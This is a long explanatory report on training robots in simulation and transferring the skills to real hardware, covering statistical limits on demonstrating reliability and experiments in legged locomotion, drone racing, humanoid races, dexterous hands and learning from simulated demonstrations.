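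The distances differ because the assessors start at different odds. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts 90% sure, at 9 to 1, needs enough clean miles to roughly double those odds, while one who starts 10% sure, at 1 to 9, needs enough to multiply them by 171. The shorter distance is only as trustworthy as the initial 90%, which might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify thoroughly, or from simulation.

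### What simulated trials can add

A simulator can run 30,000 fetches far faster than a robot can. But simulated trials measure how often the policy fails in the simulator. If the simulator may understate the real failure rate by as much as Δ, then

p_real ≤ p_sim + Δ

Running more simulations reduces the uncertainty about p_sim but does not change Δ. Suppose Porter completes ten million simulated fetches without a failure, and its engineers know that the simulator is right to within one percentage point. They can conclude only that the real robot fails less than about 1% of the time, which could still mean five failures a day. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, they would need to know that Δ is smaller than that. If they relied only on comparing simulated fetches with real ones, this would take around 30,000 real fetches, about as many as they would need without the simulator.

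Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. A small real sample will usually contain no rare failures, so a simulator that omits them will match the sample perfectly. In their worked example, a simulator passes a check that allows its estimated rate of near misses to differ from the real estimate by up to two percentage points. A further 50,000 simulated runs then produce an estimate of 2.7% to 3.0%. That range is far narrower than the error the check allowed, so it overstates how precisely the real car's rate is known.

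*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives formal limits on failure rates from simulated runs alone, assuming the simulator exactly represents reality. It also gives versions that allow for a mismatch between the simulator and reality, but the user has to supply the size of that mismatch.

Other methods combine physical and simulated trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran a robot arm's pick-and-place tests both physically and in simulation, and used the differences to correct a larger set of simulated results. This reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20 to 25% in their two more favourable cases. Running more than about 5,000 extra simulations hardly narrowed the estimate further, and the method did not reduce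 the number of physical trials needed when simulated and real scores were uncorrelated.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulation only to decide how to bet on the next real trial. For each possible failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the rate is wrong. If the gambler's wealth reaches $20, the method rules that rate out with 95% confidence. The method is valid even if the simulator is poor, and the range of failure rates it left was on average about half as wide as with other methods.

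For rare failures, however, betting cannot establish reliability in fewer trials than the rule of three. The largest allowed bet against a failure rate p multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − p) after each success. Reaching $20 therefore takes n successes, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is the equation behind the rule. Even with a perfect simulator, the robot would still need 30,000 clean fetches, because only real outcomes count as evidence in this method.

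Simulation is much more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. Suppose a flaw makes Porter drop one bin in 10,000, only when the bin is overfull and near the edge of a shelf. After 10,000 ordinary fetches, there is a 37% chance that nobody has seen it. If engineers simulate overfull bins near edges, and one in 100 of those tests reveals the flaw, 1,000 tests will almost certainly find it. But the engineers have to think of that situation, and the simulator has to reproduce the physics of the drop. Zhao and colleagues show that targeted tests can do worse than ordinary driving if testers spend most of them on situations where nothing is wrong.

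### New versions and larger fleets

A run without failures is evidence about the system that completed it. Replacing the gripper or retraining the policy makes a partly different system, and according to *Physical AI*, changing how often the policy issues commands does too. How much of the old evidence still counts depends on how sure the developer is that the change did no harm.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculated how many further miles a new version of a car would need after the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs none if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million at 80% confidence, which is more than the old version needed in the first place. The assessor had strong grounds for believing that the old version met its design target, but believes only that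 the new one is probably no worse than the old.

This limits how much fast retraining can shorten a schedule. If Porter needs 60 clean days and its maker releases a new policy every month, no version completes the test unless the maker can justify counting evidence from earlier versions. Replaying every recorded failure in simulation before each release provides some justification. *Fifty Failures a Day* cautions that simulation faithfully reproduces failures caused by layout but only approximates those caused by contact.

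Developers also can't simply extrapolate from past improvements. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would make it reliable enough for flight. But each remaining bug would appear less often than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

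A larger fleet can demonstrate reliability in less calendar time because the operation of all its robots counts toward one total. But the maker has to build and place those robots before showing that they are reliable, and pay people to deal with their failures in the meantime. One answer is to expand in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work in which safe operation on a limited scale justifies each expansion.

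### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that conditions stay the same and that trials are independent. Conditions change when a robot moves to another site or wears out. A hundred new robots can complete 30,000 fetches in a day, but that day of testing would not reveal that a gripper loosens after six months.

Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides when a driverless car should intervene. They found that if logs count errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers, the software can look safer than it is, even when assessors try to be cautious.

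Dependence between trials can make a test even more misleading. Suppose Porter works perfectly with dry cardboard but drops one bin in ten when the cardboard is damp, which happens on one day in 100. Its long-run failure rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times worse than the customer allows. Yet it has a 55% chance of completing 30,000 clean fetches over 60 days, because that is the chance that none of those days is damp. If failures were independent, a robot with the same failure rate would have practically no chance of passing. For this flaw, the test contains only 60 trials, one per day, however many bins Porter fetches. If ten robots did the same number of fetches in one warehouse over six days, they would all share the same weather, and the flawed design would pass 94% of the time.

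## Controlled experiments on walking, running and flying

Teams test reliability late in a project. Much earlier, they have to find out whether a skill learned in simulation works on a physical robot at all. Simulation has shortened that early step most for robots that walk, run or fly.

### Walking in minutes

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used one graphics card to train the four-legged robot ANYmal. Training took under four minutes for walking on flat ground and under twenty for rough ground, slopes and stairs. Earlier policies for four-legged robots on difficult ground took 12 to 120 hours to train.

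Those earlier policies also learned in simulation, so the comparison shows only how much faster simulated practice became. The training settings allow a rough estimate of the time saved over practice on a real robot. The team simulated 4,096 robots at once. Each robot made 24 decisions, at 50 a second, before the program adjusted the policy, and this cycle ran 1,500 times. One physical robot would have to walk non-stop for 34 days to gather the same experience, not counting repairs after falls.

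The simulated terrain had levels of increasing difficulty. A robot that crossed its patch of stairs got higher steps next time, up to 20 cm, and one that covered less than half the expected distance went back a level. The reward had nine parts. The main ones were for matching a commanded speed and direction, and others penalised motor effort, jerky commands and knocks to the knees and shins.

To prepare the policy for the real robot, the team randomized ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25, pushed the robots every ten seconds, and added sensor noise based on measurements from the physical machine. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, which are hard to describe with equations, so the team used a neural network to calculate the motor forces.

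The physical ANYmal then climbed up and down stairs and crossed obstacles with no further training. It was less robust than in simulation because its laser-scanned map of ground heights contained errors. The errors mattered most at higher speeds, so the team limited the robot to 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.75 in the simulated tests. In simulation, nearly every attempt on 20 cm steps succeeded. Rudin and colleagues give no success rate for the physical robot, only sample runs and a video. They also trained several other robots, but only in simulation.

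The twenty minutes cover a single training run. With early policies, the robot often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low. The team had to adjust the reward before getting a policy suitable for the hardware.

Four years later, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues at FAR, Amazon's robotics research group, trained humanoids about as quickly. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), they trained walking policies in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card and ran them on two commercial robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. The usual training method, which Rudin and colleagues had used, discards each batch of simulated experience after adjusting the policy. Seo and colleagues used methods that store experience and learn from it repeatedly, which helps when the simulation is slow, as it is on rough ground.

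The simulation randomized the robot's mass, the friction, the stiffness of the joint control and the delay between a command and the movement. For the G1, it also randomized the centre of mass. It pushed the robots every five to ten seconds, or every one to three seconds in the hardest version, which was hard to learn with the usual method.

The team also trained the G1 to copy recorded human movements, this time on four larger graphics cards. The physical robot lifted a box and completed a dance lasting more than two minutes. The paper's measurements compare learning speeds in simulation. For the physical robots, it describes demonstrations of completed movements but doesn't give the number of attempts or falls.

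Seo and colleagues argue that training speed matters because a project repeats the training many times. A team tries a policy on the robot, finds an error in the simulation, corrects it and trains again. If a project needs ten such rounds, each with one day of hardware tests and repairs, it takes 60 days with 120 hours of training per round, but only ten days and about three hours with 20 minutes per round. Even instant training would save only another three hours, so a robot like ANYmal already had most of the available benefit by 2021. Humanoids had more to gain because heavy randomization had kept their training at several hours.

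### Racing drones against human champions

In drone racing, pilots steer small aircraft through a series of gates while watching live video from an onboard camera. An autonomous drone called Swift (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) first beat champion pilots head-to-head in 2022. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) explains that Swift flew on a controlled indoor track with a stereo camera. Its developers had modeled its sensing errors using a motion-capture system, a set of fixed cameras that records a drone's exact position.

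Bahnam and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, built a drone for an April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi. The organisers gave every team the same hardware, including a single camera, and did not let anyone measure the track precisely. The Delft drone flew two laps of eleven gates in as little as 16.56 seconds, at up to 100 km/h, and won a knockout tournament against three human world champions. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, reports that no autonomous drone had previously defeated a human pilot at an international race.

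The heats were less one-sided than that sounds. The organisers' results list no finishing time for any of the three pilots who raced the Delft drone, and none for the drone itself in the final. The fastest human time elsewhere in the tournament was 19.71 seconds, so the drone was clearly quicker, but fast flying came with crashes for both the drone and the pilots.

A very small neural network, with three layers of 64 units, controlled the motors 500 times a second. The team trained it in simulation, randomizing about 30 physical properties, such as propeller thrust and motor response time, mostly by 40 to 50% in either direction. On the fastest lap, the measured forces differed substantially from the values in the basic model, though mostly by no more than 30%. The drone still flew stably when the difference was larger.

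The Delft team prepared several policies, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable one took about 23 seconds to fly the two laps and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. Most of the failures came from hardware or from work still in progress. Five failures in 43 flights are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 23%, using the same 95% convention as the rule of three.

Simulation predicted the lap times well but the crashes poorly, because it did not accurately model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. The team also had to recalibrate the camera at the track, because its flexible mount shifted after a crash or repair. To do this, they flew the course with one of their safer policies and recalculated the camera's angle from the recorded images. In a separate race with four drones flying at once, the Delft drone came third because it had no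 means of avoiding the others.

In January 2026 a human won again, when the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine final in Abu Dhabi. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes Kim waiting for the drone to make a mistake. TII Racing had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026).

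About three years passed between Swift's laboratory win and a win at an event that outsiders organised. Different teams achieved the two results, so the gap reflects the field's progress rather than one project's. Researchers first developed the idea behind the Delft network to land spacecraft, and ESA (2025) traces the racing version to work in a European Space Agency laboratory a few years before the race.

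### The Beijing half-marathons

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots on 19 April 2025 and its second exactly a year later. The winning time fell by more than two-thirds between the two races.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 21 | more than 100 |
| Winner | Tiangong Ultra, from X-Humanoid | Lightning, from Honor |
| Time | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |
| Average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
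| Winner's falls | one | one, after hitting a barricade |
| Winner's battery changes | three or four | not given in the city's report |
| How the winner found its way | followed a human runner | steered itself along a mapped course |

Only six robots finished the 2025 race, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Tiangong Ultra copied the movements of a person who ran ahead wearing a signalling device (Fortune, 2025), and operators steered most of its rivals. Tiangong Ultra's team told Global Times that each battery change took three to four minutes, so the robot stood still for between 9 and 16 minutes of the race.

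In 2026, the robot Lightning ran a half marathon faster than the human world record of 57 minutes 20 seconds. Near the end it hit a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to set it upright. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) also reports that all the robots had rehearsed the course and were followed by support crews, and that only 38% of the entries were autonomous.

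Another Honor robot finished sooner under remote control, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). It lost because a rule in Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, raising its result to about 58 minutes.

It is unclear how much simulation contributed to the two wins. X-Humanoid's technology chief told CGTN (2025) that long legs and an algorithm for imitating human runners had helped Tiangong Ultra. Engineers had also made its joints more stable and more resistant to heat and shocks. An Honor engineer credited Lightning's result to its leg length and liquid cooling, and The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the company spent a year developing the robot.

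Alan Fern, who helped build the two-legged robot Cassie at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that simulation training probably underlies Lightning's running. But he attributed the improvement since 2025 to engineering and investment, and saw no scientific advance in how the robots walk. If he is right, Lightning's speed came from better motors and cooling.

The clearest evidence about training comes from the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026. Tien Kung Omni, another X-Humanoid robot, won a 400-metre final in 45.66 seconds with its hands held up near its face. One of its engineers said in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that the team had planned a human-style arm swing, but training in simulation produced this posture instead. Swinging the arms quickly would have overheated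 the shoulder joints before the finish. A reward that penalises motor effort, as Rudin and colleagues' does, would favour this kind of posture. Training can exploit a simulator's errors, but it can also find real advantages that the designers missed.

The best 400-metre time at the Games fell from 88.03 seconds in 2025 to 38.15, and the best 100-metre time fell from over 12 seconds to 8.64, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Tiangong Ultra, the 2025 half-marathon winner, set both records. *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its technical director again credited hardware, in this case joints with more torque and speed. During the 400 metres, Tiangong Ultra tripped over a fallen rival and recovered within seconds. A different robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds and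 crashed hard just after the finish line, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026).

### Why these skills transfer

These results fit the theoretical expectation that skills with brief, simple contacts and room to recover from mistakes will transfer first. Training with random pushes lets a walking policy practice recovering.

Developers also know a great deal about the robot's own body. Its weight, dimensions and motors stay much the same wherever it goes, so engineers can measure them once and use the results at every site. Where their equations are inaccurate, they can train a neural network to replace them, as for ANYmal's motors, or randomize the simulation's parameters widely enough to cover the error, as the Delft team did. Developers couldn't use either method to find the weight of an unfamiliar object the robot has to handle, such as a stranger's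 suitcase.

The reward is relatively easy to write because a simulator already computes speed, distance and whether the robot is upright. Seo and colleagues needed fewer than ten reward terms, while earlier rewards for humanoids often had more than 20.

Sensing transferred less well in both the ANYmal and the drone experiments. ANYmal had to slow down because its height map was faulty, and the drone sometimes crashed because it misjudged its position. Two projects are limited evidence, but they suggest that the perception gap now causes more trouble for walking and flying than the dynamics gap. Faster physics simulation does little to narrow the perception gap.

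### From a trained gait to a working robot

Cassie gives some idea of the time that follows training. It ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021 with a policy trained in simulation, and in the same year Rudin and colleagues used their fast method to train a simulated Cassie on rough ground. Jonathan Hurst, who co-created Cassie, also co-founded Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. In April 2026 Hurst told Scientific American that the company had spent much of the previous two years making Digit safe to operate in a warehouse. Digit is a different machine with a harder job, so the five years from 2021 to 2026 do not measure how long one policy takes to reach customers, but they do show that the company was working on safety long after walking had become quick to train.

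Engineers were already taking ANYmal to industrial sites when its training time fell to minutes. Rudin and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on using the robot to inspect an offshore power platform.

Robots may reach the market much sooner where the movement itself is the product, because a robot that can dance for two minutes is close to what an entertainment customer wants. An executive at the robot maker UBTECH told Sun and colleagues that performing and dancing meet "real commercial demands". EYOU, which makes robot joints, sold 95,000 of them in China in 2025 and expected to sell more than a million in 2026, with most of the growth coming from entertainment robots.

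The race results don't show how long the machines would last in most other work. The 43 flights of the Delft team's most reliable policy totaled about 16 minutes of racing, and Lightning ran for 50 minutes. A robot working 40 hours a week for six months would run for over 1,000 hours, long enough for joints to loosen and motors to wear. An endurance race can still reveal weaknesses that a short laboratory trial would miss, and Honor expects its cooling system and sturdier structure to be useful in industry.

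A robot built for racing can also be poorly suited to work. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that the fastest robots have huge hip and knee motors and small, light arms used mainly for balance. None of the running events required the robots to pick anything up.

The half-marathon also did not test safety around people, since the human runners had a separate lane. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, dismissed the event as a publicity stunt for this reason and because the robots knew the course in advance. Fern was less critical and accepted that Lightning was autonomous for that particular task. But no robot in Beijing attempted the test Fern would have found scientifically interesting, which was to get through a crowded, unfamiliar market without hitting anyone.

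## Controlled experiments on grasping and handling objects

Robots that handle objects have gained less from simulation than robots that walk or fly, because contact with objects is harder to simulate and mistakes are harder to undo. In 2018 OpenAI showed that a robot hand could learn a difficult handling skill entirely in simulation. In 2026 several teams trained robots for everyday handling tasks using only simulated demonstrations. Success rates on physical robots range from about a third to over 90%.

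### OpenAI's robot hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robotic hand to turn a block to a requested orientation without dropping it. The hand had been on sale since 2005 but had few users because it was so hard to control. OpenAI's 6,144 processor cores simulated about two years of practice every hour, and the policy needed about 100 years of practice, or 50 hours of computing. Without domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics, the policy reached the same skill in simulation after three years of practice, or an hour and a half of computing, so nearly all the training went into coping with varied physics.

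In each trial, the hand received one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 successes. In simulation, the median number of successes was 50, the maximum possible. Over ten trials on the physical hand, the median was 13, and individual trials ranged from 1 to 50. A policy trained without randomization had a median of zero on the physical hand.

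Policies without memory also did worse, with a median of 3.5. This fits the theoretical result that randomized training works better when a policy can identify which environment it is in. After five seconds of a simulated trial, the contents of the policy's memory correctly predicted 80% of the time whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

The experiment depended heavily on its laboratory, where the hand sat in a cage and 16 motion-capture cameras tracked its fingertips. The team left the hand's touch sensors unused because their readings vary with temperature and air pressure in ways that are hard to simulate. With an eight-sided prism instead of a block, the median fell to 5 turns, and with a ball the hand managed only a few. Sometimes an object's edge caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. The hand also broke so often that the team called breakage one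 of its main difficulties.

A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the same model of hand a harder object, a Rubik's Cube (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them. The training program automatically widened the range of simulated physics as the policy improved. In tests of ten trials, the hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 face rotations and 20% of the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

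Some of the progress between the two experiments came from hardware. A larger wrist pulley more than tripled the life of the wrist tendon, and better tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times longer.

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020. A spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* said that other approaches, such as learning from human feedback, led to faster progress. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reports that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba still believed in the team's approach to robotics but thought it lacked some components needed for artificial general intelligence. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the method could have produced a useful robotic hand. Other researchers kept using the method. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes reinforcement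 learning in simulation as still "the workhorse" for turning objects in the hand, though newer projects also learn how the joints move from recordings of the real hand.

### Training on simulated demonstrations

Most of the 2026 experiments instead use imitation learning from demonstrations that a program or an AI agent produces in simulation. The largest, *MolmoB0T* (2026) from the research institute Ai2, uses 1.7 million simulated demonstrations.

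A scripted planner, given every object's exact position, generated the demonstrations by picking up and putting down objects and opening doors and drawers in more than 200,000 simulated scenes. The program varied the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. It also disturbed the robot's movements and kept some failed grasps that were followed by successful retries. This addresses the main weakness of behaviour cloning by giving the policy examples of how to recover from mistakes.

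The resulting policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The researchers tested it on a real arm in four rooms at two institutions, using objects that were not in its training data. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 pick-and-place trials. In the same tests, π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 39.2%.

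*MolmoB0T* attributes this lead to the data, which explains only part of it. The researchers also trained a copy of π0, Physical Intelligence's older design, on their simulated demonstrations. The copy did much better than the original π0, which had learned from real data, so simulated data gave better results when the design was the same. However, the copy's success rate was 46.5%, only seven points above π0.5, and a difference that small could easily be chance with 120 trials each. The other 33 points of the lead came from using a newer design trained on the same simulated data.

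Further tests varied the amount and diversity of the training data. The real arm got better at picking as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Raising the number of object types from 10 to 100 helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real arm, and adding more simulated homes made little difference. Each real-world test had only 30 trials and could have missed a moderate effect.

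Doors were much harder. A policy trained only to open doors succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts. On a real two-armed mobile robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults interrupted some of these trials, so the results do not measure the policy alone.

*SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for policies that each learned a single task. A two-armed robot had to put a pot on a cooktop, hang a mug on a stand, or put a phone charger in a drawer. For each kind of object, AI agents studied pictures on the internet and wrote a program that generates plausible variations, such as mugs of different heights with different handles. A person steered the simulated robot through each task once, and agents adapted that demonstration to the other shapes.

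With ten sets of objects and 1,000 demonstrations per task, the average score on real objects was 57.6%. With 160 sets and 16,000 demonstrations, it was above 96% on all three tasks. The number of shapes and the number of demonstrations rose together, so this experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

Some of these scores include partial credit, so they can be higher than the success rate. A robot that passed the mug from one hand to the other but failed to hang it got half a point, and one that opened the drawer but left the charger outside got 0.7. Each task had 100 trials, so a robot could score just above 96% despite failing to hang the mug in as many as seven trials, or failing to put the charger away in as many as 13. The pot task gave no partial credit, so its score means at least 97 successes in 100.

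Dai and colleagues also found that demonstrations that succeed in simulation can be poor training data for real robots. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write programs for the same tasks. The programs succeeded in more than 95% of simulated attempts, but policies trained on the resulting demonstrations failed almost completely on the real robot. The programmed movements had odd pauses and uneven speeds, and the robot often reached for an object while its wrist camera could not see it.

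Variety did not help if the objects were implausible. Policies trained on 40 objects per category from two other AI methods averaged 43.4% and 36.6%, compared with 84.9% for policies trained on the same number of *SimScale* objects, even though the other methods' objects varied more in appearance.

The *SimScale* policies used no real demonstrations, but the team still had to work on the physical robot. The manufacturer had listed inaccurate masses for some arm parts, so the team measured the parts and corrected the robot's controller. It then recorded how the joints responded to test movements and adjusted the simulator to match. This was ordinary system identification, which the team had to do only once for all three tasks.

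Even a single human demonstration may become unnecessary. *SkillWeaver* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let an AI agent try out sequences of learned skills in simulation and keep the ones that worked. This produced 39,100 demonstrations in 14,100 scenes.

### Simulated and real demonstrations compared

*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared equal numbers of simulated and real demonstrations on a Unitree G1 humanoid. In one task, the robot walked to a table and put a banana in a basket. In another, it squatted to pick up a hat and carried it to a cabinet. The hardest task was to carry a fruit basket, close a cabinet door with one foot and put the basket on a stool.

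The team filmed the room with a smartphone, and an AI agent built a simulated copy. People then steered the simulated robot through each task 15 times, and software adapted these recordings to new positions. The team ran 20 real-world trials of each policy on each task.

| Training data for each task | Banana | Hat | Basket | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 8/20 | 11/20 | 9/20 | 46.7% |
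| 100 simulated | 7/20 | 10/20 | 9/20 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 12/20 | 15/20 | 13/20 | 66.7% |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 11/20 | 12/20 | 9/20 | 53.3% |

A simulated demonstration was about as useful for training as a real one, at least in a room that the simulator copied closely. Simulation gave better results because the team could make more demonstrations, and it also made new situations easier to cover. When the team moved the robot's starting point or the objects, or changed which object went where, a policy whose training included simulations of those arrangements succeeded in 69 of 100 trials. The policy trained on real demonstrations, all recorded in the original arrangement, succeeded in 23.

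Simulation saved much less time here than it did for walking robots. Producing 50 successful demonstrations took 34 to 71 minutes in simulation and 61 to 101 minutes on the real robot, so simulation was on average 1.8 times as fast. Only a quarter to a third of the simulated attempts succeeded, and the software discarded the rest. Building the simulated room and its objects took another seven hours and $23. At these rates, simulation saves time overall only after about 650 demonstrations. However, machines do most of the work in simulation, while a person has to steer the real robot throughout.

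Adding real demonstrations seemed to lower the policy's success rate from 66.7% to 53.3%, but the difference could be chance. Yang and colleagues looked for a cause in a smaller test with the banana. Real demonstrations covered one half of the table and simulated ones the other. A policy trained on both succeeded in six of ten trials. The team then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with real camera images, leaving the recorded actions unchanged. A policy trained on the new data succeeded in all ten trials. This suggests that the simulated movements were good enough and the simulated images were the problem.

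In *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), mixing helped a two-armed robot lift a named object from among at least five similar ones. Each policy had 50 trials.

| Training data | Reached the right object | Lifted it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real demonstrations | 19 | 11 |
| 200 simulated | 26 | 11 |
| 2,000 simulated | 28 | 15 |
| 2,000 simulated and 200 real | 34 | 18 |

The real demonstrations used the same five objects as the test, while the simulated ones used many other objects of the same kinds. Even so, 200 simulated demonstrations led to as many lifts as 200 real ones. The three extra lifts from adding real data to the 2,000 simulated demonstrations could easily be due to chance. Together, the two experiments do not settle whether a developer with plenty of simulated data should add a little real data.

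Both experiments relied partly on real robot data, even when all the task demonstrations were simulated, because the policies started from pretrained models. The *InstructMove* policies started from π0.5, and the humanoid policies started from NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. These models learned a new task from the simulated data, but they did not have to learn everything about moving a robot from it.

A newer kind of policy, which predicts upcoming camera images along with the robot's actions, has so far done less well. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks. It succeeded in 14 of 40 real-world trials. Training took about 72 hours on 40 high-end graphics processors, compared with minutes on one graphics processor for a walking policy.

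### The dispute over data

Roboticists disagree about where the data for reliable handling should come from. *MolmoB0T* disputes what it describes as the prevailing view, that simulation needs at least some real data to bridge the gap to the real world. It argues that the main barrier is a lack of large, diverse and open simulations. The *SimScale* scores support this, provided the simulated objects are realistic as well as varied.

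Others focus mostly on real data, either from people steering robots or from robots practising on their own. They argue that real data contains the true friction, sensor noise and wear, and that a robot's own failures show what it needs to learn next. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, which has some of the best-known results, described a later model that learned from its own attempts on real robots and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. A run of that length tests wear and recovery far better than a few dozen separate trials, but the company chose the tasks. Halving a high failure rate also still leaves many failures, since a robot that goes from 10% to 5% fails 25 times in 500 jobs.

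Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks either source of data will take too long on its own. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings at the time held about one year of data, which people had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting a robot data set of similar size to the model's would take about 100,000 years.

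Goldberg does not expect simulation to fill the gap, because it works well for flying and walking but is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Goldberg proposes starting with conventional engineering, which uses separate modules for tasks such as planning a movement or filtering a sensor signal, so that engineers can test and repair each one. Combined with some learning, this can make a robot reliable enough to sell for one narrow job. The robot then collects real data while it works, and the maker uses the data to extend it to related jobs.

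*Science Robotics* published the editorial in August 2025 alongside a longer debate on the same question. According to The Robot Report, roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarised the arguments for collecting more data and for conventional engineering. The disagreement is largely about timing. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but asks how long the public and investors will wait. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expect the approach behind chatbots to produce capable humanoids within a few years.

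The one-year figure is reasonable, since the 10,000 hours behind π0.5 also come to a little over a year. But the 100,000-year figure is a poor basis for planning, because it assumes that companies never collect data any faster and that robots need as much data as language models do. Hours are also a poor measure of what a robot can learn. OpenAI's robotic hand spent all of its simulated experience, 13,000 years according to VentureBeat, on one puzzle.

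Goldberg's judgement of simulation now looks too harsh for rigid objects. Policies trained in simulation have since picked up, placed and hung many real objects they had never seen. The objection still stands for soft or delicate objects, because none of these experiments tested them thoroughly. *MolmoB0T* covers only rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, and lists soft objects and tasks with more complicated contact as open problems.

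The simulation teams also rely on conventional engineering, which makes the case for it stronger than comparing data sources alone would suggest. *MolmoB0T*'s simulated demonstrations come from scripted planners, and *SimScale*'s agents use planning software to move the arms.

### From laboratory success rates to paid work

Customers of Porter, a fictional warehouse robot, needed success rates from 96% to 99.99%, depending on how much a failure cost. The table below applies the experimental success rates to a robot that does 500 jobs a day. It can't be used to rank the training methods because the tasks differ too much.

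| Task | Real attempts | Success rate | Failures in 500 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a named object from among similar ones | 50 | 36% | 320 |
| Humanoid carrying tasks | 60 | 66.7% | 167 |
| Pick-and-place in unfamiliar rooms | 120 | 79.2% | 104 |
| Putting a pot on a cooktop | 100 | at least 97% | 15 or fewer |
| Sorting parcels for paying customers | over 100 million | about 99.4% | about 3 |

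The last row is an estimate for the sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded. Goldberg reports that they sorted over 100 million packages in 22 robot-years, or about 520 an hour per robot, and that they drop one "a few times an hour". If that means three an hour, they drop about 0.6% of packages. The figure covers only drops and comes from someone with a stake in the company, but it is consistent with what the roboticists told Epoch AI, that warehouse picking was more than 99% reliable. Ambi's customers accept these failures because people are there to deal with them.

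By this standard, only the *SimScale* policies come close to paid work, and 100 trials are too few to establish how close. Three failures in 100 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, or 40 failures a day. The highest score also came from the narrowest policy, which had learned only to put pots on cooktops. The *MolmoB0T* policy followed varied instructions in unfamiliar rooms and failed about one time in five. Simulation could therefore help a maker bring a specialised robot to market sooner, but a household robot that must be both reliable and versatile would still need much improvement.

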